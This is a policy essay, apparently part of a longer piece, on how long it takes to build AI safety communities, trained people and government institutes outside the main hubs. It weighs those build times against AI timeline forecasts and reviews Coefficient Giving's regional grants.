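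The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) has the best-documented early record. By October 2025, it had already supported Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event on the state of safety work in the country. It registered as a company on 29 December, according to the Companies House business listing *Singapore AI Safety Hub Ltd*. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* announced the hub's first research fellowship for 21 September to 4 December 2026. The fellowship was therefore due to start at least ten months after the hub opened.

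By mid-2026 the hub had also produced technical work. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, by a research engineer in Tokyo, mentions that a prototype for verifying how people run AI models attracted attention at a large Chinese AI conference. Neo Research, a project that began at the hub, published an independent audit of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model.

This was fast, but the hub started with experienced people. Members who spoke at the Singapore AI Safety Hub's launch party came from organisations such as Truthful AI, FAR.AI and Apart Research. The fellowship asks for a record of strong technical work. It pays for people to move to Singapore for three months and offers a stipend of 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, with mentors from Oxford, Tsinghua and elsewhere. Nsukka's student group can't match this timetable unless it can attract similar people. The Singapore case suggests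 that a rich, well-connected city can skip much of Leong's five-year training stage by bringing in people who have already completed it.

*A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* reports that volunteers founded AI Safety Bulgaria in 2024 and began with courses for the whole country. By mid-2025 they were starting to strengthen their in-person network in Sofia. They therefore had a national course running within about a year, before any one city had much of a community.

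The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub comes closest to a regional research programme built mainly from local people. The Latin American survey describes it as probably the largest and most established community in the region, with a couple of hundred members. Members rebuild recent safety papers in code at weekly workshops, and some receive a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. They have published on whether people can monitor an AI model by reading its written reasoning, and on using debates between models to help humans supervise them. No safety effort in the region began before 2022, so the hub took at most four years to start publishing research.

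Much of that work came out of hackathons and workshops, and some of it had co-authors abroad. Four years produced papers but no permanent place for the people who write them. The survey found no university laboratory in Latin America that works on the technical safety agenda, and its author worries that the results of a weekend sprint never grow into a research programme.

### When the money stops

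Leong's timetable assumes that nothing interrupts the group. In 2023 an organiser of Condor Camp, a residential programme for Brazilian students, described how an interruption had affected AI safety projects in low- and middle-income countries, based on his own work in Brazil and conversations with dozens of people running similar projects elsewhere.

Until November 2022, funding for experimental projects was fairly easy to get. Many projects started in poorer countries, often led by young generalists from effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied much of the field's early money and staff. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed, and other funders became slower and more cautious. Allegations of racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people in the movement damaged its reputation further, and in Brazil,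 India and Mexico, professors and other experts warned students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult. Many projects slowed down, paused or ended.

The worst period lasted only about four months. From March 2023, organisers found people much more willing to listen, after ChatGPT and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had brought AI risk into the news. Funding gradually returned, but some projects had already lost the people who ran them.

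The organiser thought this happened more often in poorer countries for financial reasons. Young people there more commonly help pay their family's bills, and many feel they will get few chances at a career, so they can't wait months for a grant decision. By the time the money came, some had found other work or no longer wanted to depend on such unstable funding. A graduate in Berkeley whose grant is late can look for another safety job nearby, but there may not be one for a graduate in São Paulo.

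A gap of a few months can therefore delay a group by years. Suppose a group on Leong's timetable loses its founder at the end of year two because a grant is four months late. If the successor has to develop the programmes again, the first capable members appear in year nine instead of year seven. Some groups lose less, and the organiser praised some people in India for using the crisis to train and prepare.

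He also had reasons to go slowly even when money was available. During the crisis he had argued for slowing the global growth of AI safety groups, because in a country with no field yet, a clumsy first attempt could put officials and professors off the subject. He advised new organisers to start by teaching a small group of colleagues, then build a record and get feedback from experienced people before approaching important decision-makers. Following this advice delays an organiser's first contact with ministers, perhaps by years.

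Condor Camp survived the crisis and focused more on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy gave it a grant of $301,197. Both Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City have since closed. The Latin American survey calls them the region's two best-known programmes but gives no reason for either closure, so they shouldn't be attributed to the events of 2022. The organiser now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Condor Camp presumably helped some students into the field, but Brazil has lost both the programme and, for now, its organiser.

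### Government institutes

Governments can build capacity faster than volunteers when they decide to fund it. Britain launched what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* cites the institute as an example of how quickly a national organisation can grow, but warns that winning such funding takes a long time in most European democracies.

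Singapore saved time by basing its AI safety institute at an existing national research centre. In 2024 it chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which has a $50 million grant and already worked on related technology (Singapore AISI, *About Us*). At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, roughly a year later at most, the government released the first substantial result, a report on joint testing with Japan (MDDI, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*). The two countries had tested the safety of language models in ten languages (US-ASEAN Business Council, *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives*, 2025). In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international scientific meeting on AI safety (Teo, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026).

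Japan shared that early success, but its institute may not have built on it. The engineer in Tokyo thinks Japan still lacks a strategy for AI safety, and that more money won't help until it has one. The engineer's employer is building a testing environment for frontier models under contract to the Japanese institute and the Cabinet Office, so the engineer has both a close view and a stake. Other people in Tokyo may disagree. Still, the contrast with Singapore is a good reason not to treat an institute's first report as proof that it has matured.

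South Korea shows that an institute doesn't have to grow out of a local community. Every six months, its institute tests the performance and safety of every model in a national competition, yet no Korean group appears in the communities directory. Nearly 200 people attended a research workshop in Seoul in July 2026, according to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), so there was evidently some interest, though many of them may have flown in.

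China took longer to form its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which existed by mid-2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, which implies that it took six to eight years to form. Several of the people behind it already had influence with the government, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. A group without such members might have needed longer.

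Brazil has hardly begun to build institutional capacity for AI safety. In March 2025, CEBRI's *Artificial Intelligence Safety & Opportunities Institute (AISO) in Brazil*, written with a technology institute in Rio, proposed a technical advisory body. More than a year later, the proposed body had no budget or legal mandate, and no Latin American government had a working AI safety institute of any kind. Planners who measure build time from the day an institute opens will miss delays like this one.

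Opening an institute also doesn't mean that officials will use it, as Australia's Medicare breach showed. Planners most need to know by what date a government had come to rely on its institute, but none of these cases includes that date.

Outside advisers may reach officials sooner. The engineer in Tokyo reports that a Philippine group, SAIPH, advised a working group of the House of Representatives on an AI bill in July 2026 and proposed a new institute for technical audits. A graduate of the group's first governance course, who works as a legislative researcher in the House, had already put the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time. Because of his job, he didn't have to win the legislators' trust from outside. Teaching AI safety to people a government already employs may be the quickest way to get an adviser it will listen to.

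### Estimates for each kind of capacity

A year or so seems realistic for building a community with a workspace where an organiser has money and a few interested people. The Singapore and Bulgarian cases both fit that estimate, and ten years is far too long. A group that started in late 2026 could expect to be running courses and events by the end of 2027.

A new regional group could take one to seven years to produce trained people, depending mainly on who joins. A working researcher or civil servant may be useful within a year, while an undergraduate who joins when the group is two years old might not be useful until it is seven. A group that starts in late 2026 could therefore produce trained people as early as late 2027 or as late as late 2033.

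An institution can publish test results within a year or two if a government pays and a suitable centre already exists. Winning officials' trust might take five to ten years, or until 2031 to 2036, but this is a guess based on one slow case in China and on other fields. The ten-year premise is therefore most plausible for the institution in the original example, though it is unproven even there.

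In the table, a "measured" figure comes from dated events in a single case, an "estimated" figure is someone's judgement based on incomplete evidence, and a "guessed" figure is not based on any data.

| Capacity | What the figure covers | Time | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community with a workspace | Arrival of a visiting founder to departure | 3–6 months | Guessed | The 2026 proposal |
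| Community with a workspace | Opening to first research fellowship | At least 10 months | Measured | SASH |
| Community with a workspace | First courses to building an in-person network | About 1 year | Measured | *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* |
| Community with a workspace | Start to full size | 4 years | Guessed | Leong |
| Trained people | Joining a group to capable research | 1–5 years | Guessed | Leong and a commenter |
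| Trained people | Start of a group to its first capable members | 3–7 years | Guessed | Calculated from the two rows above's inputs |
| Trained people | Start of a local group to published research | Up to 4 years | Estimated | *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* |
| Trusted institution | Official start to first joint test report | About 1 year | Measured | MDDI |
| Trusted institution | First concerns among scientists to a national body | 6–8 years | Estimated | Carnegie Endowment |
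| Trusted institution | Start to reliance by its government | 5–10 years | Guessed | Chinese case and other fields |
| Any of the three, by analogy | First work to a self-sustaining field | Median 18 years | Estimated | Snodin and Kinniment |

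## Which arrival dates offer the most leverage

An institute that needs five to ten years to win officials' trust would be ready between late 2031 and late 2036 if its founders started now. Whether to build it depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives later than that, and on the institute's leverage at each possible arrival date, meaning how much a given amount of work would improve the outcome if AI arrived then.

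Greenblatt believes that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon, because the field is still small and the danger is greater. William MacAskill, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can with Ord, and Mia Taylor agree that both points matter but think there is much more to consider. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle the arrival of very capable AI, published their research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, on 22 January 2026, and also released it in newsletter form as *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* MacAskill and Taylor describe the work as rough and say they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

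MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happens by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely do it, and few governments or industries outside software will have adopted much AI. By 2035, models at least as good as today's would have had years to spread through the economy, and China might be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. The comparison leaves out how likely each date is, so a planner has to combine the results with a forecast before acting on them.

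### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

The note separates two ways of doing good. Some work makes it less likely that AI takes over. Other work makes the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Their values are

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of no takeover.

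The scale runs from 0, the future after a takeover, to 1, the best future people could achieve. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.002 if the future without a takeover has a value of 0.2, and 0.004 if it has a value of 0.4. Preventing a takeover therefore achieves much less than the reduction in risk suggests if a dictator then rules forever.

Regional capacity can do both kinds of work, though courts and regulators would mostly improve a future in which people are still in charge.

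### The value of the future at three dates

To compare arrival dates for work on preventing AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chances of clearing four separate hurdles, assuming that AI doesn't take over. They multiplied the four chances to get the value of the future.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
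| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Values are "good enough" if people who hold them would arrive at the right values by reflecting well. The last hurdle includes both societies fixing their values too early and groups with different values failing to reach bargains that would benefit them all.

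Taylor's reasoning for the first row shows what drives the results. If AI research becomes automatic by 2027, she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining enough of a lead to dominate every other country, and China a 10 percent chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at 22 percent if the United States dominates and about 50 percent if China does. The total risk is

0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.237,

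which leaves a 76 percent chance of avoiding it. For 2045 she lowers the American risk to 7 percent, because AI would probably improve more slowly and the world would be better prepared, but she raises China's chance of dominance to 50 percent. The same sum then gives 73 percent, close to the 75 percent she used. So the early date does badly because of a possible American coup, and the late date because of China.

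Taylor's four chances for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the note gives 0.14. With the corrected figure, the future is worth about 1.75 times as much with a 2035 arrival as with a 2045 one, rather than 1.93 times. MacAskill's inputs for 2045 give 0.042 instead of 0.043, a negligible difference. Neither correction changes the order of the dates for takeover work, and 2035 remains the best for both authors.

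The comparison between 2027 and 2035 produces the note's main thresholds. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by *x* if AI arrives in 2027 or by *y* if it arrives in 2035. On Taylor's numbers, the two reductions are equally valuable when

0.21 × *x* = 0.27 × *y*, or *x* ÷ *y* = 1.29.

The researcher should therefore aim at 2027 only if the risk reduction would be at least 31 percent larger then than in 2035, for example 1.31 percentage points instead of 1. With MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 56 percent (0.068 ÷ 0.044, calculated before rounding).

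These thresholds are much less certain than they look. Both authors were guessing, and Taylor calls several of her inputs "illegible guesses". Lowering just one of them, her 55 percent chance of avoiding the last hurdle in 2035, to 42 percent would eliminate 2035's lead over 2027. Their absolute estimates also differ by a factor of four or five, mainly because MacAskill gives some weight to a strict definition of good values that few people would meet. Both still rank 2035 first, but this is only somewhat reassuring because they used the same model and discussed the same arguments.

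Before doing the exercise, they thought the future would probably be most valuable if AI arrived late. Afterwards, they thought a slightly different model, or the same model on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They consider the method more important than the numbers. A comparison of dates should consider what the future would be worth after a takeover has been avoided, as well as how much risk the work could remove.

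### Why researchers and funders get different advice

Whether a person should focus on short timelines depends on what they can contribute. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would reduce risk by enough extra on short timelines to justify that focus. There would be little time to train anyone else, so people who already know the field would be scarce.

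Money would be plentiful by comparison. Many people in the field hold shares in AI companies, and Forethought doubts that donors could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028. More time would let organisations expand and train staff. A slower takeoff might also let donors pay for research by large numbers of AI systems that humans could control. The note therefore advises funders to aim closer to 2035.

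A later date also gives the field time to grow. According to the note, the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other donors would also have longer to notice the danger and could solve the easiest problems first, which the note says might leave fewer good uses for the extra resources.

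For work that would improve the future if AI does not take over, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour arrival dates around 2045. They think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late, because more people will have worked on preventing it and institutions will have had more warning. If the risk were, for example, 40 percent on an early date and 20 percent on a late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more on the late date, because the chance of benefiting from it would be 80 percent instead of 60. They acknowledge a serious reason to expect more risk from a late arrival, which is that today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, while a later design might not be.

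It is unclear whether improving the future gets easier with time. Strategic understanding should improve, but the safety community would probably lose influence over AI projects as governments took more control or the leading projects moved to China. The hubs would bear most of that loss.

The note's one example directly about location is an AI safety ecosystem in China, which would probably be worth more on longer timelines because it would take a long time to build and because China's attitude to safety would then be more likely to matter. The note makes a similar point about supporting junior politicians, who need years to reach influential posts. Supporting a young civil servant in Brazil might also be worth more on longer timelines, though Brazil is much less likely than China to have a leading AI project.

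This makes the advice to funders more favourable to regional work than the advice to researchers, though not to every regional project. An institute that starts in late 2026 and needs ten years to become ready would miss the 2035 scenario by about a year. One that needs five years would be ready four years before it.

### A worked example for a ten-year project

A forecast and an estimate of residual value are enough to make a first calculation of what a slow project is worth. The calculation is only an illustration, and neither Ord nor MacAskill and Taylor make it.

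Let *p* be the chance that the capacity matures before transformative AI arrives, and *r* its residual value if it matures afterwards. Its expected value, as a share of full value, is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Ord's split of Kokotajlo's forecast supplies *p*: 28 percent for the current presidential term, 35 and 13 percent for the next two, and 24 percent from January 2037 onwards. A ten-year project that starts in January 2027 will be ready just as that last period begins, so it has a 24 percent chance of being in time. If it's worthless when late, it keeps 24 percent of its full value. If it keeps half of its value when late, the expected share is

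0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62.

The residual value, *r*, matters more here than the forecast, *p*. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 adds 38 percentage points, while raising *p* from 24 to 50 percent with *r* at 0 adds only 26.

If the real deadline falls four years after AI arrives, as in the earlier example, a project ready in January 2037 is in time for any arrival after January 2033. The chance of such an arrival is 13 + 24 = 37 percent, and with *r* at 0.5 the project keeps about 69 percent of its value.

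The four-year gap between AGI and its wider effects is an assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* attributes to regulation much of the chance that the gap will exceed three years. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that people who expect AGI soon may disagree about how urgent the danger is because they disagree widely about how long the next stage will take. The gap probably also depends on when AGI arrives. Forethought expects slower progress after a late arrival, since better software can speed up AI research sooner than better chip factories can. A country might therefore have well under four years to prepare if AGI arrives in 2028 and more than four if it arrives in 2038.

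A planner who adds four years should also use a lower *r*. Slow diffusion is one of the main reasons a late institute keeps any value, so counting it in both the delay and *r* would exaggerate the case for the project. With the four-year delay and an *r* of 0.4, the expected share is 62 percent, the same as with no delay and an *r* of 0.5.

### Newer and longer forecasts

The split in Ord's essay is probably out of date. It is based on when AI will match top human experts, and in April 2026, shortly after the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project shortened its median timelines for that milestone by about a year and a half. The August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shows the new distributions only as charts and doesn't divide them by presidential term. The AI Futures Project had not published a newer one by early October.

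Other statements allow a rough estimate of the change. In an interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research (Rodriguez and Cox (2026)). If he puts about 10 percent of his probability after 2040, the end of the 14 years that Ord mentioned in August, his probability of arrival after January 2037 might be about 15 percent. The 15 percent is an assumption, and Kokotajlo hasn't published such a figure. It would cut the expected share to 15 percent when *r* is 0, and to about 58 percent when *r* is 0.5.

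The newest forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. Kokotajlo's group gives a 5 to 20 percent chance to something like its "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Such a deal wouldn't do much to help the ten-year project finish in time, because in the group's scenario AI matches top experts by the mid-2030s, and the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year even before that. But the project could keep much of its value, because several countries in the deal would need inspectors and advisers throughout the 2030s. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan, each country regulates its own companies, all of them can check what the others are doing, and the deal eventually includes every country that controls an important part of the chip supply chain.

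Ord's own forecast is much longer. Interpolating between his one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and his median of 2038 suggests about a 55 percent chance of arrival after January 2037, and about 70 percent after January 2033. The ten-year project would keep 55 percent of its expected value if finishing after arrival made it useless, and 78 percent if finishing after arrival only halved its value.

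The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI later still. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 2050, conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Its demanding definition of AGI is a commercially available system that can beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median doesn't give the exact chance for 2037, but an *r* of 0 and an assumed *p* of 80 percent would still leave the project with four-fifths of its value.

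### When regional work beats the same spending in a hub

Keeping 62 percent of its value doesn't make a project worth funding, because the money could do something else. Let *a* be the regional project's advantage, the number of times more good it would do than the same money in a hub if both were in time. Suppose for now that the hub work is always in time. The regional project is then better when

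*a* × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*] > 1, or *r* > (1/*a* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

If *a* is 1, the regional project can't win, because a delay only reduces its value. The table shows the residual value it needs to win at three higher levels of *a*. "Any" means it wins even if it's worthless when late.

| Forecast and deadline | Chance of being in time | Expected share of value if *r* = 0.5 | *r* needed if *a* = 1.5 | *r* needed if *a* = 2 | *r* needed if *a* = 3 |
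|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, assumed newer figure, at arrival | 15% | 58% | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo, split in Ord's essay, at arrival | 24% | 62% | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Kokotajlo, split in Ord's essay, four years after arrival | 37% | 69% | 0.47 | 0.21 | Any |
| Ord, at arrival | 55% | 78% | 0.26 | Any | Any |
| Ord, four years after arrival | 70% | 85% | Any | Any | Any |

Someone who shares Kokotajlo's views can therefore still support a ten-year institute, but only if they believe it would do about twice as much good as hub work and would keep at least a third of its value if it is late. Someone who shares Ord's views needs to believe only the first claim. Nobody has measured *a* for a regional AI safety project, and it surely varies a lot depending on, for example, whether a ministry has asked for help.

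Shorter projects do better under the same forecast. Using the probability split in Ord's essay, a two-year project has a 72 percent chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives. With an advantage of 1.5, it beats the hub work even if its residual value is zero. A six-year project, ready in January 2033, has a 37 percent chance, the same as the ten-year project with a four-year extension.

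### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every late project alike, although an institute that is a few months late has lost much less than one that is nine years late. Suppose it keeps 80 percent of its value if AI arrives in the presidential term just before January 2037, 50 percent if AI arrives in the term before that, and 20 percent if AI arrives before January 2029. Weighted by the chances in Ord's split, the average residual value is

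(0.13 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.2) ÷ 0.76 = 0.44.

Short timelines thus hurt a slow project in two ways, making it more likely to be late and later on average. The formula also overvalues a project that is barely in time. It gives full value to an institute that opens a month before transformative AI arrives, even though its staff would have had too little time to prepare anyone.

In another respect it is too pessimistic, because most projects do some good before they mature. A team that will need ten years to win a government's trust might train a few dozen officials in its first two. If that training makes up a quarter of the project's full value, that quarter has a 72 percent chance of arriving in time, and the rest has a 24 percent chance. Assuming that anything too late is worth nothing, the project can then be expected to deliver 36 percent of its full value, up from 24 percent.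 A funder who pays in yearly instalments can also stop early. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the funder will have spent less than half of a ten-year budget and can decide whether the rest would do more good elsewhere.

Leverage doesn't appear in the formula either. If *k* is the number of times more good the work does when AI arrives after January 2037 than when it arrives before, the chance of being in time should be replaced by

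*pk* ÷ (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 24 percent and *k* at 1.5, this gives 32 percent. If early arrival has 1.5 times the leverage instead, it gives 17 percent. If hub work gains or loses leverage in the same way, a project with a twofold advantage would need a residual value of 0.26 in the first case and 0.39 in the second, compared with 0.34 without this adjustment. A factor of 1.5 is about as large as the differences MacAskill and Taylor found between 2027 and 2035, so leverage differences of that size change the threshold but don't settle the choice.

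Hub work can be late too. On Ord's split, a two-year project in Berkeley has only a 72 percent chance of being in time, and it may be worth little if a laboratory has already built the system the project was meant to make safe. Replacing the 1 in the comparison with 0.72 lowers the residual value that the ten-year project needs, at a twofold advantage, from 0.34 to 0.16.

The comparison also depends on how much another dollar or person would add in the hub. If Forethought is right that short timelines would leave the field with more money than it can use well, another million dollars in Berkeley may achieve little, and *a* could be high for a donor considering Accra. An experienced researcher who moved from Berkeley to Accra would give up much more than the donor, because by the same argument people like her are the hub's scarcest resource.

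## How funders have weighed the choice

Donors may have more reason than researchers to look beyond the hubs, but it is hard to tell whether the field's main funders agree. Staff at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have written a lot about short timelines and very little about geography. The grants show where the money goes but not why, since a funder can welcome applications from every country and still receive few that it wants to support.

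### The case from inside Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the people who choose its AI grants, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* because she thinks people underrate this work. She thinks many of the people that organisations such as Apollo, METR and the UK AI Security Institute are about to hire would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early.

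Bergal starts from the argument that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life almost doubles what they would have achieved alone. The argument depends on how good their own work would have been and on how easily such friends can be persuaded, and Bergal's evidence is mostly about the second.

In 2020 and 2023 her team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI laboratories and the main AI safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompts, the four most important influences on their careers. Of the 329 people in the 2023 results, 60 percent listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were listed most often, by 82 people (25 percent), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 and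 the Effective Altruism Global conferences with 38. Thirty-seven people listed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, which costs funders nothing.

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had that funder's programmes in mind. The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, and she warns against treating them as current.

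The survey is also limited to people who stayed in the field or looked likely to. Eighty-two of them named a university group among their main influences, but that would be about one in twelve of the students who went through such groups if there were 1,000, and fewer than one in a hundred if there were 10,000. The survey supports Bergal's claim that deliberate efforts can change careers, but it doesn't show how much each changed career cost, which a funder comparing Lagos with London would need to know.

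### Whether the evidence covers people outside the hubs

The published results aren't broken down by country, and the choice of respondents probably favoured the hubs. A Brazilian who joined a student group in São Paulo and now works at a laboratory in San Francisco could easily have been in the sample. If she had stayed in Brazil to advise a ministry, the team would have been much less likely to find her.

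The career stories Bergal added have the same slant. Three of the nine people were involved in AI safety at Harvard, and others came through Oxford and Cambridge. Ryan Kidd, who started in Queensland, is the clearest case of someone from far outside the hubs, and he moved to Berkeley. None of the nine built AI safety work in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Bergal chose people whose work she considers important and fairly easy to recognise, and that kind of work is mostly in the hubs.

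The prominence of university groups is still encouraging for regional organisers, because a group needs only a few students and a room. But a group at Harvard can send its members to retreats with people from Redwood, and one member got his current job at Redwood after talking to its chief executive at such a retreat. A group in Nsukka could copy the Harvard group's reading list more easily than it could arrange for its members to meet people like these.

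Bergal also lists projects she would like to see now:

- written and video material that reaches new audiences
- retreats where university students meet people already working on AI safety
- events that bring together people who disagree about AI
- introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics
- large conferences for newcomers
- programmes for mid-career professionals in the Bay Area.

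Only the last item on the list names a place. The workshops for policymakers would be the most useful to a regional organiser, because a short course for officials in Jakarta could reach people who already have influence. The list therefore allows for regional work but does not prioritise it.

### Useful work within a year

Bergal, commenting as abergal, said that most capacity-building is still worthwhile on very short timelines because many people do useful work within a year. She was less sure about high-school students, but another commenter had seen some of them do useful work that quickly.

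Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, has a similar impression. He told Bergal that each year the field seems somewhat better off because of capacity-building done that year or the year before. Neither gives figures, and both work where a promising newcomer can quickly find a mentor and a job.

The same newcomer in Lagos might learn just as fast but then wait much longer to be hired. A civil servant can use what she learns in the job she already has, as the legislative researcher in the Philippines did. So the one-year figure probably applies best to people who already have a relevant job.

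If it does transfer, the effect on a regional project is large. A new community might need a year to get its courses running, and its first members would need another year after that. On the older split of Kokotajlo's forecast, such a project is three times as likely as the ten-year institute to be ready in time. Bergal's answer is therefore a good reason to run a course for officials in Nairobi even if AI may arrive soon, though it doesn't cover how long a Kenyan institute would need to win its government's trust.

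### An open call and a search for founders

The Coefficient Giving team's open call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, sets no geographic limit and states no regional preference. Its examples include AI Safety Tokyo and the bootcamps that ML4Good runs around the world, alongside MATS in Berkeley and hypothetical groups in London and New York. Individuals and organisations can apply, and some grants last several years. The team expects to decide most applications within three months, which could be too long for a graduate in São Paulo who can't afford to wait, though applicants can ask for a faster answer.

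According to the call, transformative AI might arrive in "the coming decades". Recent job adverts are much more urgent. In *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, Coefficient Giving warns that there may be only a few years left to make a difference, and that if timelines are short, much of the good donors can do this decade may fall within a small window.

According to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the funder's Short Timelines Special Projects team starts projects that would matter most if AI arrived soon and that other teams aren't covering well enough. The team prefers its own staff to live in the Bay Area and helps pay for them to move, but this doesn't prevent it from supporting someone in Accra. The capacity-building team has no strong preference about where its staff live.

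Coefficient Giving hasn't settled how its views on timelines should affect its grants. It is advertising for a senior researcher to work on that question and on how high to set the bar for funding. Its special projects team also wants research on how public institutions, including new ones, could prepare for transformative AI. That comes close to the case for regional institutions, though the advert doesn't mention regions.

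The funder's AI governance and policy team, which gave more than $140 million in 2025, has shown the clearest public interest in other countries. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the team's head, Luke Muehlhauser (2025), listed important work that hardly anyone was doing. The first item was policy development, advice and advocacy in "many important but currently neglected countries", which he didn't name. He said such gaps remained mainly because neither his team nor other funders received promising applications to fill them.

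Muehlhauser's remedy was what he calls active grantmaking. Instead of waiting for applications, his staff describe an organisation that they think should exist, find someone who could run it, and persuade that person to take the money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that his team did more of this as its timelines shortened.

The team closed an open call on AI governance to free staff for this. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gives the closing date as 25 January 2026. The call was open to applicants anywhere in the world, according to the listing on effectivealtruism.org. The team will probably open more governance calls but hasn't decided when.

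This is the best-documented case of a funder changing how it works because of timelines, and it could help or hurt regional capacity. An organiser in Nairobi can answer an open call even if nobody in Washington has heard of her, but a headhunter has to know of her first. If headhunters take neglected countries seriously, though, they could find people who would never have thought of applying, such as a former regulator in Jakarta. Muehlhauser's examples of new projects in May 2026 included a scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors, and none was specific to a country. Because these were only examples, they are weak evidence that his priorities had changed.

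The funder's network may limit whom it finds. Muehlhauser named four colleagues he had hired out of university who soon moved a lot of money, and a reader pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Bergal expects capacity-building to do good mostly when thoughtful people who know the field deeply run it. That condition is sensible, but people in Berkeley, who can talk to others in the field in person, can meet it more easily than people in Zaria who rely on email.

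### Grants outside the hubs

Latin America has the best record of regional grants. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* lists a first grant to Condor Camp in Brazil of $301,197 in June 2023 and a second of $652,465 in 2024. The total of $953,662 is more than the $800,000 the Latin American survey estimated for the whole region, so the estimate was too low or left out work that also covered risks besides AI.

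Open Philanthropy gave $110,000 to the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which studies global catastrophic risks, for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the European Union and Latin America. It gave the organization another $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website it hoped would improve decisions about AI policy. These grants and the Condor Camp grants total about $1.28 million, though some of that money was for Europe and the website could serve policymakers anywhere.

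Other regional grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave $20,000 for the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum. Longterm Wiki's *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp* records a grant of about $51,000 for a bootcamp in 2023.

Grants to established organisations are larger. In March 2025 the London Initiative for Safe AI got about $1.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*, which is more than the $1.35 million total for the six regional grants above. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, got $25.6 million over three years. Its courses are online and a student in Zaria can take one, so some of that money builds capacity outside the hubs without appearing as a regional grant.

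This list is surely incomplete, since ML4Good's bootcamps also took place in several countries. But even if the true regional total were ten times as large, it would be about $13 million over several years, while the capacity-building team alone gave more than $150 million in 2025.

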